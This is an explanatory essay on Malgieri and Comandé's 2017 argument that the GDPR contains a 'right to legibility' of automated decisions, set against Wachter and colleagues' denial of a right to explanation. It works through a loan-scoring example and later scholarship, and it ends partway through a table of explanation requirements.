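# Malgieri and Comandé's right to legibility of automated decisions under the GDPR

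## The GDPR's rules on automated decisions and the case against a right to explanation

In 2017, the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé argued that European data protection law already gives people a "right to legibility", meaning a right to understandable information about automated decisions that affect them, such as a computer's refusal of a loan. They based this right on the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. They were responding to an article published earlier that year in the same journal, which had concluded from the same few lines of the GDPR that nobody has a right to have a particular automated decision explained.

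### The legal text

The GDPR gives rights to the "data subject", the person whose personal data an organisation processes, and puts duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process that data. Article 22 contains the GDPR's main rule on automated decisions.

- Paragraph 1 gives the data subject "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". It covers only decisions that have legal effects for the person or affect them in a "similarly significant" way. Profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's health, reliability, work performance and so on, counts as automated processing.
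- Paragraph 2 lifts that rule in three cases: the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.
- Paragraph 3 adds safeguards where the controller relies on a contract or on consent. The controller must take "suitable measures" to protect the person's rights and interests. These must include "at least" the right to human intervention, the right to express a point of view and the right to contest the decision.

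Articles 13, 14 and 15 set out what a controller must tell people about the processing of their data. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person directly, and Article 14 when the data come from somewhere else. Both require the controller to provide the information unasked. Article 15 is a right of access, which people have to invoke themselves. All three articles contain the same clause, in 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h). It requires the controller to disclose the existence of automated decision-making covered by Article 22 and, "at least in those cases, meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the "significance" and "envisaged consequences" of the processing for the person. The GDPR defines neither "meaningful" nor "logic".

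None of these articles contains a right to an explanation of a decision. That right is mentioned in recital 71, which is part of the preamble. The recital's list of safeguards that should accompany automated decisions is nearly the same as the list in Article 22(3), but it adds "specific information to the data subject" and the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". The location matters because recitals guide the interpretation of articles but, unlike articles, create no duties for controllers by themselves.

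The idea of a right to explanation spread largely through a paper for machine-learning researchers, Goodman and Flaxman's *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016). They wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" such a right, and based this on the safeguards of Article 22 and the "meaningful information" clause. By early 2017, other academics, the UK's data protection regulator, a House of Commons committee and the technology press were making similar claims.

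### Two distinctions

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, set out to show that the GDPR does not create such a right. They began by asking what people meant by "explanation".

One kind of explanation describes how a system works in general, including the data it considers, its decision tree or criteria, and the purpose and possible consequences of its output. Wachter and colleagues call this "system functionality". Another kind gives the reasons for a specific decision, such as the weight the system gave to each feature of an applicant's file or the reference group to which it assigned her.

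Their other distinction is between explanations given before a decision (*ex ante*) and after it (*ex post*). Before a decision, a controller can explain only system functionality, because nobody can give the reasons for a decision that has not yet happened. Afterwards, the controller can also explain the reasons for the decision.

Their example is credit scoring. Before scoring an applicant, the company can tell her which types of data it uses, that the purpose is to produce a score, and that lenders may use the score to set her interest rate. After scoring her, it can also tell her her score, which of her data counted and how heavily. They acknowledge one exception. If the model is simple or linear and the company discloses it fully, she could in principle work out the result in advance.

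On this analysis, Goodman and Flaxman had claimed a right to an *ex post* explanation of a specific decision. Wachter and colleagues looked for that right in three parts of the GDPR: the safeguards in Article 22(3), the notification duties in Articles 13 and 14, and the right of access in Article 15.

### Recital 71 and the drafts

Wachter and colleagues accept that recital 71 would require an *ex post* explanation of specific decisions if it were binding, but they argue that it is not. They start from a 1989 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, which held that a recital may "cast light on the interpretation" of a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". A recital can therefore help to settle what an ambiguous article means. But they argue that Article 22(3) is clear about the minimum it requires. On their reading, a controller that provides the three safeguards named in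 the article has complied, so the recital is not needed to settle what that minimum is.

They also argue from the rule of law. A right for the data subject implies a duty for the controller, and a controller that breaches such a duty can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. They say that punishing a company for neglecting a duty that no article states would conflict with the right to a fair trial. In their view, the scope of a right can be open to interpretation, but its existence must first be "beyond doubt".

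The argument depends mainly on the step about ambiguity. The words "at least" make the three safeguards a minimum, and "suitable measures" is an open phrase. Wachter and colleagues accept that a court could one day interpret that phrase to include an explanation. The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that Article 22(3) did not require explanations as it stood in 2017, and it leaves open how courts might interpret it later.

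Wachter and colleagues cite the drafts to show that the omission was deliberate. The European Commission's original 2012 proposal contained no right to explanation, but the Parliament wanted one. Its civil liberties committee adopted a report by Jan Philipp Albrecht, a Green member, which was tabled for the full chamber on 22 November 2013, according to the European Parliament's *Personal data protection* (2013). The Parliament's text, as Wachter and colleagues quote it, would have barred significant decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and it put a right to "human assessment and an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" in the article. In its December 2014 draft, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, left the explanation out of the article and suggested adding it to the recital that became recital 71. The three institutions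 negotiated the final text, which followed the Council on this point.

Wachter and colleagues infer from this that the legislators deliberately made the right non-binding. It is good evidence that the drafters did not simply forget to make it binding. It is weaker evidence of what they wanted the recital to do, because the inference rests on a comparison of texts, and the texts would look the same if the Parliament had compromised by giving up the binding rule and keeping the words as a guide to interpretation. The drafts also explain why recital 71 is unclear. In the Parliament's version, "such assessment" plainly meant a human's assessment. The recital kept the phrase but mentions only "human intervention", so it is less clear which decision the explanation should cover.

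### Why the information clauses do not fill the gap

Wachter and colleagues' argument about Articles 13 and 14 is mostly about timing. The controller must give notice under Article 13 when it obtains the data, before it decides anything, so it can explain only system functionality. Under Article 14, a controller that gets data from a third party has up to a month to notify the person and might reach a decision in the meantime. Wachter and colleagues mention this but do not think it changes the nature of the duty. They also point out that the clause shared by the two articles refers to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22 (paragraph 4 restricts the use of sensitive data such as health or ethnicity) but not to paragraph 3, which contains the safeguards. The text lacks the link that Goodman and Flaxman had drawn between the information duties and the safeguards.

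Article 15 is harder for them, as they admit. A person can request access at any time, including the day after a refusal, so the argument from timing fails. If "meaningful information about the logic involved" can include the reasons for a decision, Article 15 is where a right to those reasons would be. Wachter and colleagues give several grounds for reading it no more widely than Articles 13 and 14:

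- The wording is identical in all three articles, and they treat the three as a unit: Articles 13 and 14 create duties to notify, and Article 15 creates the matching right to ask.
- "Envisaged consequences" looks to the future. It makes little sense to ask a controller to envisage the consequences of a decision it has already taken. Since "logic involved" stands in the same clause, they read it the same way, as referring to the system in general. The German version, which speaks of the effects the controller is aiming at (*angestrebte Auswirkungen*), supports this in their view.
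- Recital 71 speaks of "an explanation of the decision reached". If the legislators had meant Article 15 to deliver the same thing, it would be odd to use such different words.

Of these arguments, the contrast with recital 71 seems the most persuasive. The argument from "envisaged" is less secure, because a clause can list both future and non-future items, and a refused applicant may still want to know what the refusal will lead to. Wachter and colleagues themselves write that one "cannot be certain" on semantics alone, so they look to history to settle the question.

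### The record under the 1995 directive

The GDPR replaced the Data Protection Directive of 1995. Unlike a regulation, a directive leaves each member state to write its own law, so by 2017 there were two decades of national practice to examine. The directive also had a right of access, which included "knowledge of the logic involved" in automatic processing, at least for automated decisions (Article 12(a)). If national legislators and courts had understood "logic involved" to mean general functionality, the GDPR's near-identical phrase would probably mean the same.

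Wachter and colleagues report that controllers in France and the United Kingdom had to reveal the factors they took into account but not the exact weight of each. Copyright and trade secrets limited this duty further.

Germany is their most detailed case. Its data protection act contained a right to learn the "logical structure" of the automated processing, which implemented the directive's right of access. The same section separately let people who had received an unfavourable automated decision ask for the main reasons and an explanation. German legislators added this second right of their own accord, and they would not have needed it if access to the "logic involved" already covered the reasons for a decision. German courts also protected trade secrets. In a January 2014 case about a request to SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, the Federal Court of Justice held that a person may learn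 which data went into her score, but not the formula, the weighting of the elements or the make-up of the reference groups.

The paper acknowledges most of the limits of this evidence. Courts had rarely tested the provision. The German judges in the SCHUFA case found that there had been no automated decision because a human made the final choice about credit, so they declined to rule on how much of the "logic involved" a company must disclose. In a 2007 decision, Austria's data protection commission stated that access would extend to the criteria and their weighting, so that the person could understand how the decision came about, subject to a case-by-case check for trade secrets. That statement was hypothetical, since the applicant had not invoked the relevant section, but it shows that one authority found the wider reading natural. The record favours Wachter and colleagues on what controllers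 had to disclose in practice, but it contains less evidence about what the provision's words could mean.

Scholars also disagree about the effect of changing the directive's "knowledge of the logic involved" to the GDPR's "meaningful information" about that logic. Wachter and colleagues think the new wording is narrower, because the GDPR places the phrase among forward-looking terms. Cotogni (2024), in *The Explainability of Automated Decision-Making*, a history of the EU's rules, argues the opposite, because the added word "meaningful" obliges the controller to convey the rationale and the criteria behind the decision.

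### The right to be informed

According to Wachter and colleagues, the GDPR gives people only a "right to be informed". Under this right, people can learn that a controller uses automated decision-making, how the system works in general and how it is likely to affect them, but they cannot demand the reasons for the decision in their own case.

Even this right is narrow. It attaches only to decisions within Article 22(1), so a controller might escape it by having an employee nominally sign off on what the computer produced. The Parliament's "or predominantly" would have made that harder, but it did not survive the negotiations. Recital 63 allows trade secrets and intellectual property to limit access, though not to the point of "a refusal to provide all information". Any future right to explanation built on Article 22(3) would be narrower again, since that paragraph covers only decisions based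 on contract or consent. It would also depend on whether Article 22(1) forbids automated decisions by default or merely lets people object to them. Member states had split on this under the directive, with Germany and seven others treating the equivalent article as a prohibition and the UK as a right to object. (The Court of Justice has since read Article 22(1) as a prohibition.)

Wachter and colleagues describe four ways in which a right to explanation might still arise. Member states could legislate for one, controllers could offer explanations voluntarily, and courts could derive the right from either Article 22(3) or Article 15. They consider the two routes through the courts the most plausible. They state the argument for the Article 22(3) route with some sympathy: the right to contest a decision may be "meaningless if the data subject cannot understand how the contested decision was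 taken". They are less convinced by the Article 15 route and call that outcome "plausible (but unlikely)".

Wachter and colleagues described the missing right to explanation as a critical gap, warned that the GDPR might prove "toothless", and wanted legislators to act before it took effect in 2018. The first of their eight recommendations was to add the right to Article 22(3), where it would be legally binding, although they also asked legislators to weigh the risk to innovation of requiring every automated method to be interpretable by humans. They wanted legislators to reword Article 22 as a clear prohibition and close the "solely automated" loophole. Where trade secrets prevented an explanation, they proposed that a trusted third party audit the system, including its individual decisions. Malgieri and Comandé shared much of this concern, but argued that the binding text already did more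 than Wachter and colleagues thought.

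## Malgieri and Comandé's argument for a right to legibility

Malgieri and Comandé published their reply, *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, in *International Data Privacy Law* in November 2017 (volume 7, issue 4, pages 243 to 265, DOI 10.1093/idpl/ipx019). Comandé was a professor of private law at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa. Malgieri was a doctoral researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and a research affiliate at Sant'Anna, where he had studied law. They base the right to legibility on Articles 13 to 15 and Article 22, which are binding, so their argument does not depend on recital 71 creating a duty by itself.

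### What legibility means

Malgieri and Comandé begin with algorithms that decide whether someone gets a mortgage or how much she pays for insurance. They also mention "subtler" uses, in which companies exploit a consumer's particular vulnerabilities to influence what she buys. The people affected often do not know about these algorithms and could not understand them if they did. Even the controller cannot understand some machine-learning systems. Malgieri and Comandé describe the problem as a lack of "readability" and "legibility" for the people concerned.

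Malgieri and Comandé call data and algorithms legible when they are both transparent and comprehensible to individuals. *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property*, the Sant'Anna School's summary of their work, says the concept is meant to rule out transparency without full comprehensibility and comprehensibility without full transparency. For example, a bank that published the source code of its scoring system would be transparent, but few applicants could read the code. If the bank instead wrote "we look at your finances and decide whether you can afford the loan", applicants would easily understand the explanation but learn almost nothing from it.

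This differs from the distinctions that Wachter and colleagues drew, which concern whether an explanation covers the whole system or one decision, and when the controller gives it. Both a description of a whole system and the reasons for one refusal can be legible or illegible. Malgieri and Comandé can therefore argue about the word "meaningful", which is in the binding text, instead of "explanation", which is not.

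Whether information is comprehensible depends on who receives it. In *How should an explanation be?*, Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025) give the example of a rejected loan applicant, who needs a fundamentally different explanation from a data scientist debugging the same model. They also note that humans can directly understand only a few kinds of model, such as linear models and decision trees. Other models are usually explained through simplified approximations, which never match the model perfectly. A controller can therefore make its information less accurate by making it easier to understand.

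Malgieri and Comandé cite their own earlier writing for the word "legibility", but computer scientists were already using it. In *Human-Data Interaction* (2014), Mortier, Haddadi and colleagues proposed a new field that would study how people deal with data, and made legibility one of its three themes, along with agency and negotiability. The two uses are similar enough that Malgieri and Comandé may well have borrowed the term, directly or indirectly. Their own contribution was to treat legibility as something the GDPR already requires.

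### Reading the articles together

Wachter and colleagues examined the safeguards in Article 22(3) and the information duties in Articles 13 to 15 separately, and found no right to explanation in either. Malgieri and Comandé argue for interpreting these provisions as parts of one system. The reasoning behind such a reading has four steps:

1. Article 22(3) gives people the right to express their point of view and to contest an automated decision.
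2. To contest a decision, a person has to find something wrong with it, such as an error in her data or a criterion that the controller should not have used.
3. Articles 13 to 15 require controllers to provide information about the logic of the same automated decisions that Article 22 covers.
4. "Meaningful" information is therefore information that is full enough and clear enough for the person to use her rights under Article 22.

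Other parts of the GDPR support the fourth step. Article 12(1) requires controllers to provide the information covered by Articles 13 to 15 in an "intelligible" form and in "clear and plain language". This strongly supports the comprehensibility half of legibility. According to recital 63, people have a right of access so that they can "be aware of, and verify, the lawfulness of the processing", and it is hard to verify the lawfulness of a decision from a general description of the system. Custers and Heijne (2022), in *The right of access in automated decision-making*, likewise call the right of access essential for people to exercise their other rights.

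By reading the provisions together, Malgieri and Comandé reject Wachter and colleagues' premise that the information duties are independent of the safeguards. As Wachter and colleagues had noted, the information clause does not refer to Article 22(3), so the joint reading relies on the purpose of the provisions. This is a normal way to interpret EU law, but it leaves more room for disagreement about how much information that purpose requires.

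The argument also has a gap, because Article 22(3) does not cover automated decisions authorised by national law. Such a law must contain suitable safeguards, but the GDPR does not require them to include a right to contest the decision. If the national law does not provide that right, the first step of the argument fails, although the controller must still provide meaningful information.

### Human involvement in name only

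Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". Malgieri and Comandé argue that a decision can still fit this description when a human takes part only nominally, as when an employee approves whatever the computer produces. Wachter and colleagues had feared that controllers could use such approvals to escape Article 22. Both sides consider the practice an abuse but disagree about whether the existing text already prevents it.

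The GDPR's wording supports Malgieri and Comandé's reading fairly well. The word "based" refers to what determined the decision, and an employee who approves a result without considering it does not help determine it. The opposite reading would also make Article 22(3) easy to avoid. A controller could escape its duty to provide real human intervention on request by having an employee approve every result without considering it.

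The main evidence against Malgieri and Comandé is that the legislators dropped the Parliament's words "or predominantly". But those words would have extended the rule to cases in which a human makes some real contribution, so dropping them does not show that the legislators wanted to exempt cases in which the human makes none.

The claim is therefore strongest for pure rubber-stamping and weaker where an employee reads each file but nearly always agrees with the computer. An employee who agrees in 99% of cases may be careless, or the model may be good, and an outsider cannot tell which without knowing how the employee works.

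### Marketing and prices

A decision must also have legal effects or affect the person in a "similarly significant" way. Malgieri and Comandé argue that such effects can include manipulative marketing and price discrimination, in which a company charges people different prices for the same thing based on what it knows about them. This follows from their article's opening concern with exploited vulnerabilities. It weakens Wachter and colleagues' conclusion that the right to be informed is narrow, because companies personalise advertisements and prices far more often than they decide on loans. It does not contradict any particular step in Wachter and colleagues' argument about explanations.

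The text supports this claim only partly. The word "similarly" sets a high standard because it compares the effect with a change in someone's legal position. Recital 71 gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment over the internet without human intervention. Some prices could meet that standard. If an insurer quotes a driver a premium so high that she cannot insure her car, the effect on her is much the same as a refusal. A shoe shop that charges her 3% more than the next customer does not affect her in a comparable way.

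Marketing is an even harder case because it is not obvious that showing someone an advertisement is a "decision" about her. One advertisement also rarely has a large effect, though hundreds aimed at a compulsive gambler might. Article 21 of the GDPR separately gives people an unconditional right to object to direct marketing, including the profiling behind it. This suggests that the legislators did not think of Article 22 as the main rule for advertising, though nothing in Article 21 excludes Article 22 in serious cases. The claim is defensible if it means that marketing and pricing can sometimes have significant effects, but it would be wrong as a general description of them.

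### Architecture and implementation

Malgieri and Comandé's central claim is that "meaningful information" means legibility of both an algorithm's architecture, or how it is built, and its implementation, or how the controller uses it in practice. The Sant'Anna School makes a similar division when it says the aim is for people to be able to understand "the functioning and the impact of algorithms" for themselves.

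This division fits the wording of the information clause. The "logic involved" corresponds most naturally to the architecture, while the "significance" and "envisaged consequences" of the processing depend on its implementation. Two banks could buy the same scoring software, but one might refuse everyone below a certain score while the other sends low scorers to a loan officer. An applicant could not learn from a description of the software alone how her score would affect her.

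Here Malgieri and Comandé reject Wachter and colleagues' premise that Article 15 requires only a general, forward-looking description of the system. They expect controllers to reveal more. Their article refers to the disclosure of "specific decisions rationales", meaning the reasons for individual decisions, in a sentence quoted by Iglesias, Shamuilia and Anderberg (2019) in *Intellectual Property and Artificial Intelligence*.

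How well the text supports this depends on which part of the claim is at issue. The information must be comprehensible, because Article 12 requires it. That it must cover the practical use of the system is also a reasonable reading of "significance" and "consequences". The step to the reasons for an individual decision is less secure. It has the support of the right to contest, and of the fact that a person can use Article 15 after the decision. Against it stand the identical wording of Articles 13 to 15 and the contrast with recital 71. In 2017 neither side could prove its reading from the words alone. (The Court of Justice has since ruled on the clause, and Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, concludes that the judgment "arguably confirmed" a right to an explanation.)

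Malgieri and Comandé also raise a practical objection to their own argument when they write that machine-learning systems may be unintelligible to their controllers, who then could not explain them. According to Sant'Anna School, their answer is that the GDPR leads to "legibility-by-design", so controllers have to consider legibility when they build or choose a system. On this view, a company that has bought an unintelligible system cannot use its ignorance as an excuse. Some controllers might therefore have to give up a more accurate model or accept an approximate explanation of it.

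### Trade secrets

Malgieri and Comandé accept that trade secrets can limit the right of access, but argue that data protection rights generally outweigh them. Wachter and colleagues had stressed the limit on access, and the German judgment on SCHUFA showed how restrictive it could be.

Malgieri and Comandé go further in a sentence that Iglesias and colleagues quote, writing that a controller does not harm its "proprietary assets" merely by revealing why it reached particular decisions and how it audits its system. If they are right, there is usually no conflict to resolve, because the controller can answer the applicant without giving away anything valuable.

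Recital 63 protects trade secrets but does not allow a controller to refuse all information. This minimum is very low, since a controller could meet it by revealing a single trivial fact. Wachter and colleagues argue that a recital cannot create a right to explanation. If so, Recital 63 cannot by itself create an exception for trade secrets either. Article 15(4) does contain a binding exception to protect the rights of others, but it refers to the right to obtain a copy of one's data, not to the duty to provide meaningful information.

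EU law on trade secrets also supports Malgieri and Comandé's position. Recital 35 of the 2016 Trade Secrets Directive states that the directive should not affect people's rights under data protection law, in particular the right of access. Together, the texts support a preference for data protection, but they do not contain a method for applying it. Iglesias and colleagues reviewed the literature for the European Commission's research centre in 2019 and found that recent guidelines and studies had not developed one.

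### The legibility test

Malgieri and Comandé recommend that controllers carry out a "legibility test" to check whether they are providing meaningful information about the logic of their automated decisions. In this self-assessment, the controller examines its own system and the information it gives to people.

To assess the architecture, a controller would need to establish which data the system uses, where they come from, how the system turns them into a result and whether an ordinary applicant could follow the description. To assess the implementation, it would need to know what it uses the result for, what its employees do with the result and what has happened to the people the system has already assessed. EU regulators have since recommended similar disclosures. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) lists good-practice suggestions such as telling people how the controller built any profile,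 including the statistics used in the analysis, and why the profile is relevant to the decision.

According to the Sant'Anna School, Malgieri and Comandé also expect transparency to give companies an opportunity to audit their algorithms and correct biases they did not know about. A bank that has to explain why it counts how long an applicant has lived at her address might notice that it is penalising recent immigrants and that the input hardly improves its predictions. This gives controllers their own reason to do the test properly.

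A weakness of the test is that the controller assesses its own explanations. A company can easily convince itself that its explanation is clear, especially if the people judging it also built the system. The test would be more reliable if the controller tried its explanations on real applicants, or if a regulator could inspect the results.

### A loan refusal under the two readings

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice between the two readings. A bank gives each applicant between 0 and 100 points for income, payment record and time at her current address. It multiplies the points by fixed weights, adds up the results and refuses anyone who scores below 60. One applicant has the following figures:

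| Input | Weight | Her points | Added to her score | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 70 | 35 | 50 |
| Payment record | 0.3 | 40 | 12 | 30 |
| Time at address | 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 57 | 100 |

She misses the cut-off by 3 points, and the bank refuses the loan.

Under the right to be informed, the bank has to tell her that it uses an automated score, that the score depends on these three kinds of data and that a low score leads to refusal. It might add that income counts most. She lost more points on her payment record (18) than on her income (50 minus 35, or 15), but she would probably conclude from these true statements that her income was the problem.

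Under legibility, she would also learn that she scored 57 against a cut-off of 60, how many points she received for each input, and that her payment record lowered her score the most. Suppose the record includes missed payments by another customer with the same name. Without them, she would have 80 points for that input, which would add 24 to her score instead of 12 and bring her total to 69. She would then have a specific ground for contesting the refusal. If the record were correct, she could still work out what would have changed the result, such as 50 points for her payment record or 65 for her time at the address.

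Under the narrower reading, she might still find the wrong entry and have it corrected, because Article 15 also entitles her to a copy of her personal data. But she would have to guess that the entry mattered to the decision. Wachter and colleagues accept that publishing all of a simple model's weights and its cut-off in advance could let people predict its result. Yet even if the bank had done this, she would have calculated her score from her real payment record and expected the bank to accept her.

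Information about implementation would also help her. Suppose a bank employee has to click to confirm each refusal and has overruled the computer in 2 of the last 1,000 cases. These figures do not prove that the employee's role is nominal, but they give her a reason to ask what the employee checks, and so whether Article 22 applies.

Malgieri and Comandé's claim that disclosing individual reasons does not harm trade secrets is too categorical for a model as small as the one in this example. The applicant's points and total would give a competitor one equation with three unknown weights, which is not enough to recover the formula. But three applicants with sufficiently different figures could pool their results and solve for all three weights. The claim is safer for a model with hundreds of inputs, although the bank would then find it much harder to tell the applicant which inputs led to her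 refusal.

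## How other scholars replied and how the authors developed the idea

### Whether the right exists

Selbst and Powles's *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), another reply to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, appeared directly before Malgieri and Comandé's article in the same journal issue. It also argued from the binding text, concluding that Articles 13 to 15 contain "a right to explanation, whether one uses the phrase or not". On this reading, information is "meaningful" if it at least enables the person to exercise her rights under the GDPR and human rights law, so how much the controller has to say varies from case to case.

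The two replies agree that a general description of the system may not count as "meaningful" information, but they differ on which rights the information has to serve. Malgieri and Comandé connect it mainly to Article 22, and above all to the right to contest a decision. Selbst and Powles include every right in the GDPR, such as the right to have false data corrected. Their standard therefore still works when a national law authorises a decision without giving a right to contest it, whereas Malgieri and Comandé's argument has a gap there. But Selbst and Powles's standard is less definite than Malgieri and Comandé's requirement to describe architecture and implementation, because a controller first has to work out what someone might want to do with the information.

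In *Do Algorithms Rule the World?*, Brkan, a law professor at Maastricht University, uses a method closer to Malgieri and Comandé's. She criticises Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi for examining the provisions separately. She reads Articles 13 to 15 together with Article 22, and argues that the right to contest would be an "empty shell" if people received a decision without any explanation. As a precedent, she cites the Court of Justice's 2014 *Google Spain* judgment, which combined the right of access and the right to object in the 1995 directive to derive what became known as the right to be forgotten. The judgment shows that the Court is willing to derive a right from several provisions, though not that it would do so here.

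Brkan relies on recital 71 more than Malgieri and Comandé do. The Court's case law forbids using a recital to contradict an article, but she argues that an explanation would not contradict Article 22(3) because it would only add to the minimum safeguards there. She also thinks the legislators put the explanation in the recital as a compromise and left the final decision to the Court, although the drafts alone cannot prove this.

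As a fallback, Brkan argues that people should have a right to an explanation at least when a decision uses sensitive data, because the information clause mentions Article 22(4). But the clause mentions Article 22(1) in the same way, so its wording doesn't single out decisions that use sensitive data. Her better argument is that someone who suspects discrimination cannot check for it with only a general description of the system.

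She is more specific than Selbst and Powles about what an explanation should contain. Ideally, the controller would disclose the input data, the factors that influenced the decision, their relative importance, and a reasonable explanation in words of why it reached the decision. She expects technical and legal obstacles to make the factors and their importance hard to disclose, so in practice people would probably receive only a text giving the crucial reasons.

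These replies all assume that people need reasons in order to contest a decision effectively. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, accept that reasons would help but deny that the GDPR makes them a precondition. They point out that the GDPR does not say what happens when someone contests a decision, and describe four possibilities:

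- A human decides again and ignores the algorithm.
- A human decides again and takes the algorithm's result into account.
- A human checks the data and the processing, and the algorithm decides again.
- The algorithm decides again without any human involvement.

In the first case, they argue, knowing the reasons for the old decision would make no practical difference to the new one. This is a fair objection to the claim that contesting always requires an explanation, but it is less convincing when the original data were wrong, because a human who starts again from the same false record may well make the same mistake. The applicant also has to decide whether contesting is worth the trouble, which is difficult without knowing why she was refused.

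### Whether controllers can explain their systems

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell still maintained that the GDPR contains no binding right to explanation, but they wanted controllers to explain individual decisions. They proposed "counterfactual explanations", which describe the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the result. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000 and would have offered her one if it had been £45,000.

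Let f be the model, x the applicant's data and y the result she wanted. The controller looks for the data x′ closest to x for which f(x′) = y, and tells her how x′ differs from x. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell leave the choice of distance measure to the circumstances. They also recommend giving several counterfactuals, since the closest one may be useless to her, for example if it involves something she cannot change.

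The controller does not have to explain the model's inner workings, so the method works even for a system with millions of variables. It also reveals little that a competitor could use. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds for contesting it, and show them what to change next time. They wanted controllers to provide the explanations for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, including those that are not solely automated.

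The earlier example of the refused loan shows a weakness of giving only one counterfactual. The applicant could have gained the 3 points she lacked with 6 more points for income, 10 more for her payment record or 15 more for time at her address. If the bank measures distance by the total number of points changed, the closest counterfactual is the one about income. The bank would truthfully tell her that a higher income would have got her the loan. She would then have no reason to look for the mistake in her payment record, though a second counterfactual might have led her to it. In Malgieri and Comandé's terms, a single counterfactual is easy to comprehend but not very transparent.

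Other kinds of explanation face greater technical difficulties. A bank can explain a fixed formula because somebody wrote down each step, but a neural network derives its own combinations and thresholds from past cases. The GDPR uses the term "automated" processing, which suggests fixed steps, but its examples include predicting people's work performance and economic situation, and organisations often use learned models for such predictions. Researchers can estimate which inputs moved a learned model's score. But the model may have learned only that certain inputs tend to accompany unpaid loans, and an applicant who asks why the bank considers her a risk usually wants more than a correlation.

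*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) argues that legal explanations presuppose causes and justifications, which most machine-learning systems cannot meaningfully provide, and that counterfactuals do not make up for this lack. On this view, explanations can help someone audit a system but cannot by themselves make its decisions legitimate.

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, are more optimistic about the technology. They say that meaningful information about an algorithm's logic is "more technically possible than commonly thought", because researchers can estimate how much each input counted in cases close to the applicant's own. They acknowledge as exceptions that the inputs may not correspond to anything a person would recognise, and that adding an explanation facility to an old system may not be feasible.

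They also describe a law that already demanded this kind of detail. Under France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 and a decree of March 2017, public authorities must on request disclose:

- how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- the data it processed and their source;
- the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights, as applied to the person's situation;
- the operations it carried out.

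The French rules also cover systems that only support a human decision. They do not apply to private companies, so they would not help someone whose bank refused her a loan. But they show that one legislature considered individual explanations practical enough to require.

There are also legal limits, and Brkan discusses those protecting intellectual property, state secrets and other confidential information held by public authorities. Edwards and Veale add that the GDPR covers only personal data. If a self-driving car injured a pedestrian because of how it processed data about traffic and road conditions, the GDPR would give the pedestrian no right to information about that processing. These limits apply to legibility as much as to explanation because both depend on the same articles.

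### Whether an explanation helps the person who receives it

Edwards and Veale's main objection is that a right to explanation may do little good even if it exists and controllers can comply with it. People first have to use the right, and requests for access to personal data already take a lot of time and persistence. According to Edwards and Veale, mainly journalists and insiders use these requests effectively. Few people can get legal aid for a dispute with a company, and data protection authorities often lack the staff and expertise to help.

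An explanation may also fail to reveal what is wrong. If a system treats women worse than men, people may notice only by comparing many decisions. A woman who learns exactly how the system scored her still does not know how it scored everyone else. And an explanation comes after the decision, which is often too late to help her.

Edwards and Veale warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which the right gives people the illusion of a remedy. They compare it with consent to privacy policies, which people accept without reading. They would keep individual rights but want more attention paid to other measures, including impact assessments before a system goes into use and agencies that act on people's behalf.

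The objection is strongest for discrimination and other patterns across many people, and weaker for individual mistakes, such as a wrong payment record, which the person concerned is often best placed to spot. It also does not affect Malgieri and Comandé's legal argument, because the right can exist even if it is of little use.

Malgieri and Margot Kaminski, an American law professor, later addressed the problem in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*. The paper starts from Article 35, which requires controllers to assess high-risk processing before they begin it. A controller must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people and set out measures against them. Kaminski and Malgieri argue that this assessment can also serve as one of the "suitable" safeguards that Article 22 requires, and that it connects individual rights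 with oversight of the whole system.

Their proposal, published in 2021, is that the controller should reuse the assessment to produce explanations in layers. One layer covers the system as a whole, another its effects on groups, and a third the individual decision. In the loan example, the bank would explain how it tested its scoring system, whether the system refused recent immigrants unusually often, and why it refused this applicant. This answers much of the objection, because the bank has to do the work before anyone complains and the group layer can reveal a pattern that no single applicant could see.

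The controller still assesses itself, which is also a problem for Malgieri and Comandé's legibility test. The GDPR does not generally require controllers to publish their impact assessments, so a bank could write a careful assessment but disclose very little of it.

### From explanation to justification

Malgieri also came to think that explaining a decision was not enough. In work from 2021 quoted by Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, he argues that a controller should justify its decision by showing "why it is a legally acceptable (correct, lawful, and fair) decision". The controller would do this in a statement proving, among other things, that its system is not discriminatory, obscure or unlawful.

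The bank explains its decision if it tells the refused applicant that her payment record lowered her score. To justify the decision, it would also have to show that it obtained the record lawfully, that the record is accurate, and that using it does not unfairly disadvantage a protected group. Under the 2017 argument, she receives enough information to find a fault, whereas a duty to justify would require the bank to show that there is none. Article 5(2) of the GDPR partly supports such a duty, because it requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply with data protection principles, including lawfulness and fairness. But it does not expressly require them to send this evidence to each person they assess.

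Comandé worked on what an explanation should be like in practice. In their 2025 article, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, including Comandé, set out five technical and five legal requirements, which they call "desiderata":

| Requirement | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Technical | How easily the recipient can understand the explanation |
| Fidelity | Technical | How closely it reproduces the model's results |
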